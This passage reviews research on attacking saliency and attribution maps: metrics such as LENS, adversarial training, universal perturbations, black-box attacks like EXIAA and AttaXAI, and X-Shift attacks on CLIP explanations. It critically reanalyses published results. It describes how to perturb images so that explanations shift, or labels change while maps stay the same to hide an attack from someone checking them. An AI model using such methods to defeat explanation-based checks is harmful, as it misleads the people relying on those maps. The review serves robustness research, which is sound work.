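| 13, 15, 17, 19 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the middle row, pixel 4 is next to pixels 3 and 5, so it counts twice toward precision but only once toward recall. Reporting both precision and recall prevents a single well-placed pixel from hiding the loss of its neighbors.

For rank correlation, Kamath and colleagues replace each score with the average over its window and then compute ρ or τ as usual. If noise changes neighboring scores independently, averaging over a 3 × 3 window shrinks the typical error to a third, and a 7 × 7 window to a seventh. An attack that dims a whole region changes neighboring scores in the same direction, so averaging removes little of its effect. The paper also proves that averaging can't increase the Euclidean distance between two maps, so existing upper limits on how far a gradient map can move still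 apply.

### How noise and the attacks rank afterward

The next table compares the perturbations on integrated gradients maps of ordinarily trained networks. The ImageNet network is SqueezeNet, which Ghorbani and colleagues also used.

| Dataset and window | Perturbation | Top-k intersection | LENS-precision | LENS-recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 × 3 | Top-k attack | 46% | 94% | 62% |
| | Center attack | 58% | 96% | 71% |
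| | Random signs | 74% | 98% | 88% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 3 × 3 | Top-k attack | 38% | 94% | 91% |
| | Center attack | 56% | 94% | 93% |
| | Random signs | 54% | 95% | 94% |
| Flower, 5 × 5 | Top-k attack | 18% | 51% | 41% |
| | Center attack | 42% | 67% | 72% |
| | Random signs | 82% | 97% | 97% |
| ImageNet, 7 × 7 | Top-k attack | 5% | 32% | 28% |
| | Center attack | 9% | 21% | 40% |
| | Random signs | 31% | 85% | 85% |

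All the scores rise because a larger window can only add matches. A LENS score is therefore never lower than top-k intersection, and the increase alone is not evidence that the maps are stable. The useful comparison is between the LENS scores for different perturbations.

Noise is now the weakest perturbation on every dataset, though on Fashion-MNIST the margin on recall is less than a percentage point. On ImageNet, by top-k intersection, the top-k attack displaced 95 percent of the top pixels and noise displaced 69 percent, a ratio of only 1.4. By LENS-recall, the attack moved 72 percent of them out of the neighborhood and noise moved 15 percent, a ratio of nearly 5. On the flower photographs, switching from top-k intersection to LENS-recall raises the ratio from about 5 to 20.

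On photographs, accounting for pixel location widens the gap between random noise and the optimized attacks. Noise mostly reshuffles pixels that are close together, as expected if many of them have nearly equal scores, while the attacks move importance elsewhere. This agrees with Ghorbani and colleagues' examples, in which noise left the overall shape of the map mostly intact.

Kamath and colleagues instead emphasize that the attacks themselves look weaker under LENS. This is true on the two 28 × 28 datasets, where LENS-precision stays above 93 percent. But 100 randomly placed windows of 3 × 3 pixels would cover about 68 percent of an image that small, so even unrelated maps could score well. On one digit, the map made after adding the shared noise pattern looked less like the original map than the one made after adding separate noise, yet the shared-noise map got the higher LENS score (1.00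 against 0.99).

The attacks in the table optimize other objectives, so the LENS scores are only upper limits on the maps' worst-case similarity. Kamath and colleagues tried to build a stronger attack by putting LENS-precision into the objective, but it was weaker than the original top-k attack by both top-k intersection and LENS-precision. They conclude that attacking measures like LENS-precision may take fundamentally different ideas.

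### What people saw

A survey tested whether LENS matches human judgment. Participants saw a flower photograph and two unlabeled integrated gradients maps in random order, one from the original image and one from a perturbed copy. They chose among five answers, including that the maps were similar and both explained the image well, or that only one explained it well.

| Perturbation of the image | Top-1000 intersection | LENS-precision, 7 × 7 | Preferred the original map |
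|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k attack, first image | 34% | 93% | 30% |
| Top-k attack, second image | 8% | 52% | 19% |
| Random noise | 36% | 80% | 6% |

The first and last rows support the complaint about top-k intersection. Its values are almost the same in both, but participants preferred the original map five times as often when the other map came from an attack as when it came from random noise. However, LENS-precision wrongly rates the attacked map as closer to the original than the noisy one.

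Kamath and colleagues leave out people who thought neither map explained the image, then count every answer except a preference for the original map as agreement with LENS. By that count, 70, 81 and 94 percent agreed. But the count includes two groups who noticed a difference between the maps. One group said that the maps were dissimilar and both explained the image well, and the other even preferred the perturbed map. The survey was probably small as well, since the percentages match 19 of 27, 22 of 27 and 29 of 31 answers.

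### Spreading out the top pixels

Kamath and colleagues trace part of the fragility to maps whose top pixels all fall in one small region, even when the image has several important parts. Their remedy picks the highest-scoring pixel, excludes the window around it, picks the highest-scoring pixel that remains, and repeats until it has k pixels. LENS then compares the spread-out sets from the original and perturbed maps.

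On one attacked flower photograph, the combination raised the score from 14 percent with ordinary top-k intersection to 95 percent with LENS-recall using 5 × 5 windows. On average, it greatly narrowed the gap between noise and the top-k attack.

| Dataset and window | Perturbation | LENS-recall, ordinary top pixels | LENS-recall, spread-out pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flower, 5 × 5 | Top-k attack | 41% | 95% |
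| | Random signs | 97% | 97% |
| ImageNet, 7 × 7 | Top-k attack | 28% | 73% |
| | Random signs | 85% | 87% |

Much of this apparent robustness probably comes from covering most of the image with windows. A flower photograph has 16,384 pixels, and 1,000 windows of 5 × 5 pixels have a combined area of 25,000 pixels. If placed at random, they would cover about 78 percent of the photograph. The spacing rule reduces their overlap, which likely raises the coverage to 90 percent or more. For ImageNet, the estimated coverage is 61 percent with random placement and roughly 70 percent with spacing. The scores after the top-k attack are therefore close to what two unrelated maps would get.

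The selection can also be unstable. Suppose five pixels in a row score 3.9, 4.0, 3.0, 0 and 1.0, and k = 2. With w = 1, the procedure takes pixel 2, which rules out pixels 1 and 3, and then takes pixel 5. If noise swaps the first two scores, it takes pixels 1 and 3 instead, so one near-tie changes both choices. Results without the LENS windows fit this explanation, since the spread-out sets overlapped by only 46 percent after noise on flowers, compared with 82 percent for ordinary top pixels.

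The same example contradicts the paper's claim that this procedure always finds the spaced set with the highest total importance. Pixels 2 and 5 add up to 5.0, while pixels 1 and 3 would have given 6.9.

### How wide the window should be

The paper tested windows of 3 × 3, 5 × 5 and 7 × 7 pixels (w = 1, 2 and 3). The definition allows wider windows, and with a wide enough one, no change is counted. On the strip, w = 4 would match background pixel 13 to pixel 9 on the leaf.

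The right width depends on what the user does with the map. A three-pixel shift in importance doesn't matter to someone checking whether a classifier relied on the flower or the grass. In a scan where a sign of disease is only a few pixels wide, the same shift could move the highlight from the diseased spot to healthy tissue beside it. For uses that depend on individual pixels or small groups of them, strict top-k intersection measures a real problem, and random noise does real damage too.

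A researcher who doesn't know how people will use the map could report the score at several window widths, along with the score unrelated maps would get at each width. As the window grows, the score would recover quickly if the perturbation only reshuffles importance among neighboring pixels, but not if it moves importance across the image.

### Adversarial training on a larger dataset

In their abstract, Kamath and colleagues report that adversarial training makes attributions more robust on smaller datasets but that the advantage disappears on larger ones. For integrated gradients on flower photographs, adversarial training raised top-k intersection from 18 to 59 percent under the top-k attack and from 82 to 90 percent under random noise. On Fashion-MNIST, it raised the intersection from 38 to 74 percent under the attack and from 54 to 88 percent under noise. On MNIST, the intersection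 rose from 46 to 54 percent under the attack but fell from 74 to 69 percent under noise.

The larger dataset is ImageNet, tested with a ResNet-50 on about 500 images. The table shows how much of the map survived random sign noise. GradSHAP is a variant of integrated gradients with randomly chosen baselines. Layer-wise relevance propagation distributes the class score backward through the network, layer by layer.

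| Attribution method | Top-1000 intersection, ordinary → adversarial training | LENS-recall (7 × 7), ordinary → adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient | 38% → 17% | 79% → 72% |
| Gradient × input | 33% → 17% | 78% → 73% |
| GradSHAP | 23% → 17% | 65% → 73% |
| Integrated gradients | 26% → 19% | 71% → 73% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 10% → 24% | 25% → 41% |
| DeepLIFT | 29% → 56% | 76% → 97% |

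Whether adversarial training makes a saliency method more stable depends on the method and the metric. It made four of the six methods less stable when measured by top-k intersection, but only two when measured by LENS-recall. DeepLIFT improved considerably on both measures.

These ImageNet results also cover only random noise. Adversarial training prepares a network for optimized perturbations, but the paper doesn't test whether it would protect ImageNet maps against the top-k or center attack. The noise results can't answer that question, since adversarial training on MNIST helped against the attack but hurt against noise.

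### Choosing comparison images by the network's output

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, object to the choice of images as well as the metric. They proposed in December 2025 that a robustness test should compare only images that the network itself treats as similar. An image x̃ counts as similar to x if its score for the predicted class differs by at most δ and its Euclidean distance from x is at most ρ:

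|S(x) − S(x̃)| ≤ δ and ‖x − x̃‖₂ ≤ ρ

The robustness score is the average Euclidean distance between the map of x and the maps of such images.

They criticize both noise and optimized attacks as ways to make comparison images. Adding uniform noise of up to 0.05 to one image, or about 13 steps if pixel values run from 0 to 1, changed the network's label about half the time. Noise of up to 0.06 changed it 85 percent of the time. An optimized attack keeps the label, but in their view it measures the network's vulnerability, not the quality of the attribution method.

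Instead, they train a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks in which one learns to produce images that the other can't tell from real ones. They train a new pair for each image, on about 1,500 copies of it, with extra penalties to control the class score and keep the label. On digits, CIFAR-10 images and chest X-rays, their measure ranked the attribution methods in the same order for an accurate network and a poorly trained one, while older measures ranked them differently for the two networks.

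This measure is useful for choosing an attribution method, but it doesn't replace an attack. Because it is an average, it can miss a rare and very damaging perturbation, just as random noise can. The condition on the class score wouldn't exclude such perturbations. In the two-unit model described earlier, the optimized perturbation replaced every top feature and lowered the score by only 0.05, whereas Kiourti and colleagues show generated images for δ = 5.

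The training procedure also departs from the definition. It sets no explicit limit on the distance ρ, and the generated images can lie fairly far from the original. The penalty on the class score, as printed, is zero once the score has dropped by δ or more, so it pushes images toward the edge of the allowed range but doesn't stop them from passing it.

### Ordinary corruption and attacks on medical images

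Clinicians are more likely to encounter a compressed or grainy scan than one altered by an attacker. *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition* (Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues, *Machine Learning*, January 2026) compares both kinds of change on skin photographs, retinal scans and chest X-rays of 224 × 224 pixels, across eight networks and ten attribution methods.

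Much like the top-k attack, this attack lowers the average score of the original top pixels, with a small penalty to keep the label from changing. The researchers ran it for 100 steps with ε = 2 on 100 images per method. For ordinary corruption, they reduced the contrast, compressed the images as JPEG files, or added speckle noise, a grainy distortion.

The new measure also allows for small shifts. It averages each map over 3 × 3 windows and scales the result to add up to 1. The agreement score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a standard distance between probability distributions) between the two resulting maps. The table gives this score for a ResNet-50 on skin photographs. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of the image.

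| Attribution method | Attack | Lower contrast | JPEG | Speckle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| *Accuracy of the network* | *91%* | *90%* | *77%* | *73%* |

For the first four methods, JPEG compression and speckle changed the maps about as much as the attack did. For Grad-CAM, the attack changed them much more. This fits the tests by Mehrpanah and colleagues, in which Grad-CAM withstood noise much better than it withstood an attack.

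The columns compare perturbations of different sizes. The attack changes each pixel value by at most 2 steps, while compression and speckle were strong enough to cut accuracy by 14 and 18 points. The network had changed its prediction on many of those images, so a change in the map is to be expected. Reducing the contrast can change pixel values by much more than 2 steps, but it hardly affected accuracy and disturbed every map except SmoothGrad's less than the attack did.

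The result was different for the vision transformer ViT, where the attack reduced agreement less than lower contrast or speckle did. Repetto and colleagues tested ViT with AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers. Agreement was 0.87 after the attack, 0.80 with lower contrast and 0.55 with speckle. Either AttnLRP resists optimized changes well or the attack failed to find the damaging ones.

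Unrelated maps can also get high agreement scores. Two maps in which every pixel scores 1 or 3 at random would reach about 0.91 even before the averaging, because neither concentrates importance in any area. The simple gradient's maps may therefore have changed a lot despite scoring 0.75 after the attack. Their SSIM, a measure of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images, was only 0.29.

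These results are directly useful to a hospital that wants to know whether compressing its scans will alter the saliency maps. They don't show how much of the attack's effect comes from optimization. Measuring that would require testing random sign noise at ε = 2 on the same 100 images.

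## One perturbation for many images, and a one-step attack without gradients

The top-k attack runs a separate search for each image, so an attacker who can't see the image in advance can't use it. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Susceptible to Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Ehsani Oskouie and Farnia, 2022) showed that a single precomputed perturbation can alter the gradient maps of a significant fraction of test images. The attacker still needs the network's derivatives to compute the perturbation, but can then add it unchanged to every image, for example by tampering once with a scanner's software.

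### Two ways to compute a shared perturbation

Ehsani Oskouie and Farnia propose two methods. The first is a gradient-based search much like the per-image attack, but its objective covers a whole sample of n images:

maximize (1/n) × Σᵢ D(I(xᵢ), I(xᵢ + δ)) over δ, within the perturbation budget

The gradient of this average is the average of the images' gradients. If half of those gradients point toward a brighter pixel and half toward a darker one, they mostly cancel.

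The second method uses principal component analysis, which finds the direction that a set of vectors has most in common. It treats opposite vectors as the same direction, which suits this problem because small perturbations δ and −δ change a gradient map by about the same amount.

In an invented example with two pixel values, one image's map is most sensitive along (1, 0) and another's along (−0.8, 0.6). Their average is (0.1, 0.3). Overlap here is the absolute value of the dot product between vectors of length 1, so 1 is perfect alignment. Scaled to length 1, the average has an overlap of only 0.32 with each vector, while the first principal component, (0.95, −0.32), has an overlap of 0.95 with each.

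The input Hessian leads to the same kind of calculation. If Hᵢ is the Hessian at image i, the total squared change in the images' gradients is approximately

Σᵢ ‖Hᵢδ‖² = δᵀ (Σᵢ Hᵢ²) δ

Among perturbations of a given Euclidean length, one along the top eigenvector of the summed matrix makes this total largest. This eigenvector is also the first principal component of the rows of all the Hessians, computed without subtracting their mean. However, a few very sensitive images can dominate the total, which also includes changes that only rescale a map.

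### Why images share a direction

One reason to expect a shared direction is that every image passes through the same weights. In the one-unit model described earlier, for example, the most damaging direction is the same for every image.

But a universal perturbation may scramble many maps and leave others intact. In the two-unit model used earlier to explain random noise, the optimized perturbation lowers u₁ by 0.707 and raises u₂ by the same amount. It swaps the two groups of features only if u₁ initially exceeds u₂ by less than 1.41. If u₂ is already larger, the same perturbation widens the gap and leaves the ranking unchanged.

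Most of the evidence for shared directions in real networks comes from attacks on labels. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found the shortest label-changing perturbation for each of many photographs. Most of these perturbations lay close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the image. If they had pointed in unrelated directions, a universal perturbation would have had to be about as long as random noise with the same effect.

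To test whether the subspace mattered, the researchers drew a random direction from its first 100 dimensions. A perturbation along it changed the labels of nearly 38 percent of new images, compared with 10 percent for an ordinary random direction. Their optimized universal perturbation changed 85 percent. All three perturbations had a Euclidean length of 2,000, equivalent to about 5 brightness steps per pixel value.

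Finding such directions takes few images. In *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017) used 64 images to construct perturbations that changed the label on more than 60 percent of 50,000 images. They used singular vectors of the derivatives of a network's hidden layers, which are closely related to principal components. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) offers a theoretical explanation of why such methods succeed in changing labels.

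Evidence about curvature is more relevant to saliency maps. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) used the Hessian to find the directions in which the boundary between two classes curves most. They combined the directions from 100 CIFAR-10 training images and tested them on 1,000 unseen images. The boundary near those images also curved far more along the leading shared directions than along random ones.

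This suggests that the same directions would disturb gradient maps, although the paper doesn't test that. For any direction v of length 1, the curvature term vᵀHv is at most ‖Hv‖ in magnitude, where ‖Hv‖ is the size of the change in the gradient, so strong curvature along v implies a large change in the gradient. However, the measurements apply to the difference between two class scores at the boundary, and a map usually explains one score at the image itself.

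Perturbing images along the shared directions may also change their labels. Fawzi and colleagues found that noise confined to the 200 leading directions changed labels much more often than noise that avoided them. A universal attack on saliency maps must therefore find a pattern that disturbs the maps without changing the labels of many images.

Ning, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Interpretations*, show that a universal perturbation can at least do the reverse, changing the label while keeping the map nearly the same. They first observed that ordinary universal perturbations, designed to change labels, also visibly shift class activation maps and Grad-CAM maps. They then trained a generator to produce perturbations that largely avoid this shift, so that someone checking the map wouldn't notice the attack.

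### Compared with per-image attacks and noise

On any single image, the best universal perturbation can't do more damage than the best perturbation designed for that image with the same budget, because the universal perturbation is also one of the candidates for that image. But Ehsani Oskouie and Farnia point out that a perturbation tailored to one image is suboptimal for an unknown or constantly changing input.

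A universal perturbation should still disrupt saliency maps more than random noise does, because it concentrates its length on the shared directions. But its advantage over noise may not be as large for maps as it was for labels.

The advantage may also shrink on networks trained to resist attacks. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) found that in adversarially trained models, the perturbations that changed individual images' labels had no common direction. If the same is true of perturbations that change saliency maps, adversarial training would protect against a universal attack even where each image is still vulnerable to a perturbation computed for it alone.

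### An attack that sees only predictions and explanations

Many services show users a prediction and perhaps a heatmap but keep the network's weights private. *EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, November 2025) presents an untargeted, three-stage attack designed for this situation.

1. The attacker classifies the original image and notes the runner-up class, the one with the second-highest probability. From a collection of images of that class, the attacker picks the one that the network classifies most confidently. If the original is a dog and the runner-up class is "cat", this is the most confidently recognized cat.
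2. The attacker requests an explanation of the cat image and selects the color values with the highest positive attributions. The setting top-k is the share of positive values to select, so 0.1 means the top tenth.
3. The attacker blends the selected values into the same positions in the dog image.

If x is the original image and x̄ the attack image, each selected value becomes

x̂ = (1 − α)x + αx̄ = x + α(x̄ − x)

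All other values stay the same, and clipping then keeps the result within the valid range. With α = 0.06, a selected value with brightness 200 in the dog image and 80 in the cat image becomes 192.8. The largest change at this α is about 15 brightness steps, nearly twice the limit of 8 in the original top-k experiments, but only the selected values change.

The goal is to change the dog image's saliency map as much as possible, but the method never obtains that map, so it can't search for the changes that would disturb it most. The choice of cat image rests on an intuition that features from a class to which the network already assigns a relatively high probability will cause the most confusion. Tests on CIFAR-10 support this. Images from the runner-up class did at least as well as the average of the other classes, and the most confidently classified images did better than those ranked 95th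 to 100th in confidence.

*Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Vitrack Tamam, Lapid and Sipper, 2022) describes an earlier attack on images that used only the network's outputs and explanation maps, although Pesce and colleagues write that previous methods needed access to the model. The attack, AttaXAI, estimates a useful direction without derivatives by drawing random perturbations, scoring the results, and shifting the next round of draws toward the better ones.

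AttaXAI is a targeted attack that imitates the map of another image, though one could easily change its scoring rule to reward distance from the original map instead. Its main drawback is its budget of 50,000 queries per image. At 10 milliseconds per query, one image would take over 8 minutes, and a service could notice the traffic. *EXIAA* uses a single blend, so it avoids this repeated querying but gets no feedback.

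### When Gaussian noise did better

Pesce and colleagues tested their attack on ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-18 and the vision transformer ViT-B16. They compared it with Gaussian noise on maps made with simple gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP, which averages DeepLIFT attributions over several references. For simple gradient maps at α = 0.06 and top-k = 0.1, the attack changed the ResNet-18 map by 61.3 percent, compared with 52.2 percent for noise. The gap was much wider on ViT-B16, where the attack changed the map by 75.4 percent and noise changed it by 40.7 percent.

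Noise sometimes changed the saliency map more than the attack did. For DeepLIFT SHAP on ResNet-18, with α = 0.03 and top-k = 0.01, noise changed the map by 15.1 percent and the attack changed it by 11.5 percent. Across integrated gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP on ResNet-18, noise had the larger effect in 18 of the 20 comparisons at the two smallest top-k settings. These settings alter the fewest values, so the changes are the hardest to notice and the most useful to an attacker.

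The paper doesn't give the standard deviation of the noise or explain how it depends on the attack's settings. The noise results rise with both α and top-k, so the researchers evidently adjusted the noise. Noise changed the network's confidence by almost exactly the same amount for every attribution method tested, even though the attack alters different values for each method. The researchers therefore probably based the noise on α and top-k, not on the measured size of each attack.

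The noise also seems to have been a milder perturbation than the attack. Noisy images were more similar to the originals, as measured by SSIM, and changed the network's confidence less. At α = 0.06 and top-k = 0.1, the attack changed ResNet-18's confidence by an average of 2.50 percentage points, compared with 0.93 for the noise. The attack may therefore have changed the saliency map more partly because it perturbed the images more strongly.

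A fairer comparison pairs the attack with a stronger noise setting that changes confidence no more than the attack does. The following table does this using the published results. The attack always uses α = 0.06 and top-k = 0.1, and the numbers in parentheses are average changes in confidence, in percentage points.

| Network and map | Change from attack | Change from stronger noise |
|---|---|---|
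| ResNet-18, simple gradient | 61.3% (2.50) | 68.1% (2.50) |
| ResNet-18, integrated gradients | 57.5% (2.34) | 75.6% (2.15) |
| ResNet-18, DeepLIFT SHAP | 52.8% (2.33) | 69.9% (2.16) |
| ViT-B16, simple gradient | 75.4% (1.76) | 76.4% (1.69) |
| ViT-B16, integrated gradients | 62.4% (2.64) | 65.3% (1.72) |
| ViT-B16, DeepLIFT SHAP | 109.3% (2.41) | 113.2% (2.24) |

Noise now does at least as well as the attack in every row. The attack keeps a small advantage on ViT-B16 at some other settings. For example, with α = 0.03 and top-k = 0.8, it changed the simple gradient map by 68.1 percent, while noise with almost the same effect on confidence changed it by 64.0 percent. The stronger noise may also be easier to see, so only a test with equally visible perturbations could show which is better.

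### A change that may not be a reordering

The percentages measure how much the scores changed, not how much the ranking did. Pesce and colleagues add up the absolute differences between the original scores z and the new scores ẑ, then divide by the original total:

change = Σ |z − ẑ| / Σ |z|

They don't normalize the maps first, so this measure can count a harmless rescaling as a larger change than a complete reversal of the ranking. In an invented map with scores of 5, 3 and 2, doubling every score gives a change of 100 percent, although no pixel changes rank. Reversing the order, to 2, 3 and 5, gives only 60 percent.

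The 75.4 percent result on ViT-B16 could in principle come from multiplying every score by 1.754, which would leave the ranking unchanged. Some reordering is much more likely, but the figure can't show how much. Values above 100 percent are also ambiguous, since tripling every score gives a change of 200 percent. Normalizing the maps and reporting top-k intersection would distinguish reordering from scaling.

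The measure also makes the difference between architectures hard to interpret. If blending tends to enlarge a vision transformer's gradients more than a ResNet's, the transformer's maps would seem more fragile even if the two models' rankings were equally stable.

It is also unclear how many images kept their predicted label, because the attack does not check this and the paper reports average changes in confidence instead. The average change was small at low settings but reached 16.8 points for DeepLIFT SHAP on ResNet-18 at the highest settings, where the model may have assigned some images to the runner-up class.

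### Vision-language models

*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, May 2026) extended attacks on explanations to CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. CLIP converts an image and a phrase such as "a bench" into lists of numbers called embeddings, and a high cosine similarity between them means a good match. The explanation map shows how closely each patch of the image matches the phrase, with the best matches brightest.

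Each step of X-Shift follows the gradient of the objective with respect to the image, and an attacker would normally need the model's weights to compute that. X-Shift therefore assumes much more access than the blending attack does. The researchers nevertheless call it grey-box and say that it needs no access to the model's parameters. They consider the attack realistic because CLIP's weights are public.

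It is also targeted. The attacker chooses an unrelated phrase, such as "ground", and tries to make the map follow it while the predicted label stays "bench". The main term of the loss is

−(average similarity of the top K patches to the phrase) + a × (average similarity of the other patches)

where a is a weight. Lowering this loss makes some patches match the phrase closely and the rest match it less. Further terms protect the label and favor the chosen phrase over other phrases in each patch. Another is meant to concentrate the map, but as printed it is the negative entropy, and minimizing that would spread the map out. The printed algorithm also moves the image in the direction that raises the loss, so the code presumably differs from the paper.

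To measure transfer, Babadi and Karimipour computed perturbations on one CLIP model and tested them on others. They report the overlap of the top patches divided by their union. In the table, this is converted to top-k intersection, where lower numbers mean a larger shift.

| Computed on | Tested on ViT-L/14 | Tested on ViT-B/16 | Tested on ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 64% | 88% | 92% |
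| ViT-B/16 | 81% | 61% | 83% |
| ViT-B/32 | 77% | 74% | 73% |

The perturbations displaced 27 to 39 percent of the top patches on the model they were designed for and 8 to 26 percent on the others. Those from ViT-B/32 transferred best. The experiment had no random-noise control, and noise of the same size might also displace a tenth of the top patches. Four of the nine published overlaps exactly match fractions that a single image could give if "top patches" meant the top quarter (30/68, for instance), so the table may be based on very few images.

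The overlap is also measured on the map for the attacker's phrase. Someone who wants to know why the model answered "bench" would look at the map for "bench", which could change more or less than the map for "ground".

In two further tests, Babadi and Karimipour compared X-Shift with standard attacks on labels. The label attacks displaced more of the top patches, but they could change each pixel value by up to 128 brightness steps, compared with 4 for X-Shift. They also changed the predictions, while X-Shift kept both the same.

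It is less clear that the explanation term causes the map to change. The researchers repeated the attack with parts of the loss removed, and in their table, the version without the explanation term displaced more top patches than any other. However, they write that this version barely changes the map. Two rows of the table may have been swapped, but as published, the numbers don't support the claim that every part of the loss is necessary.
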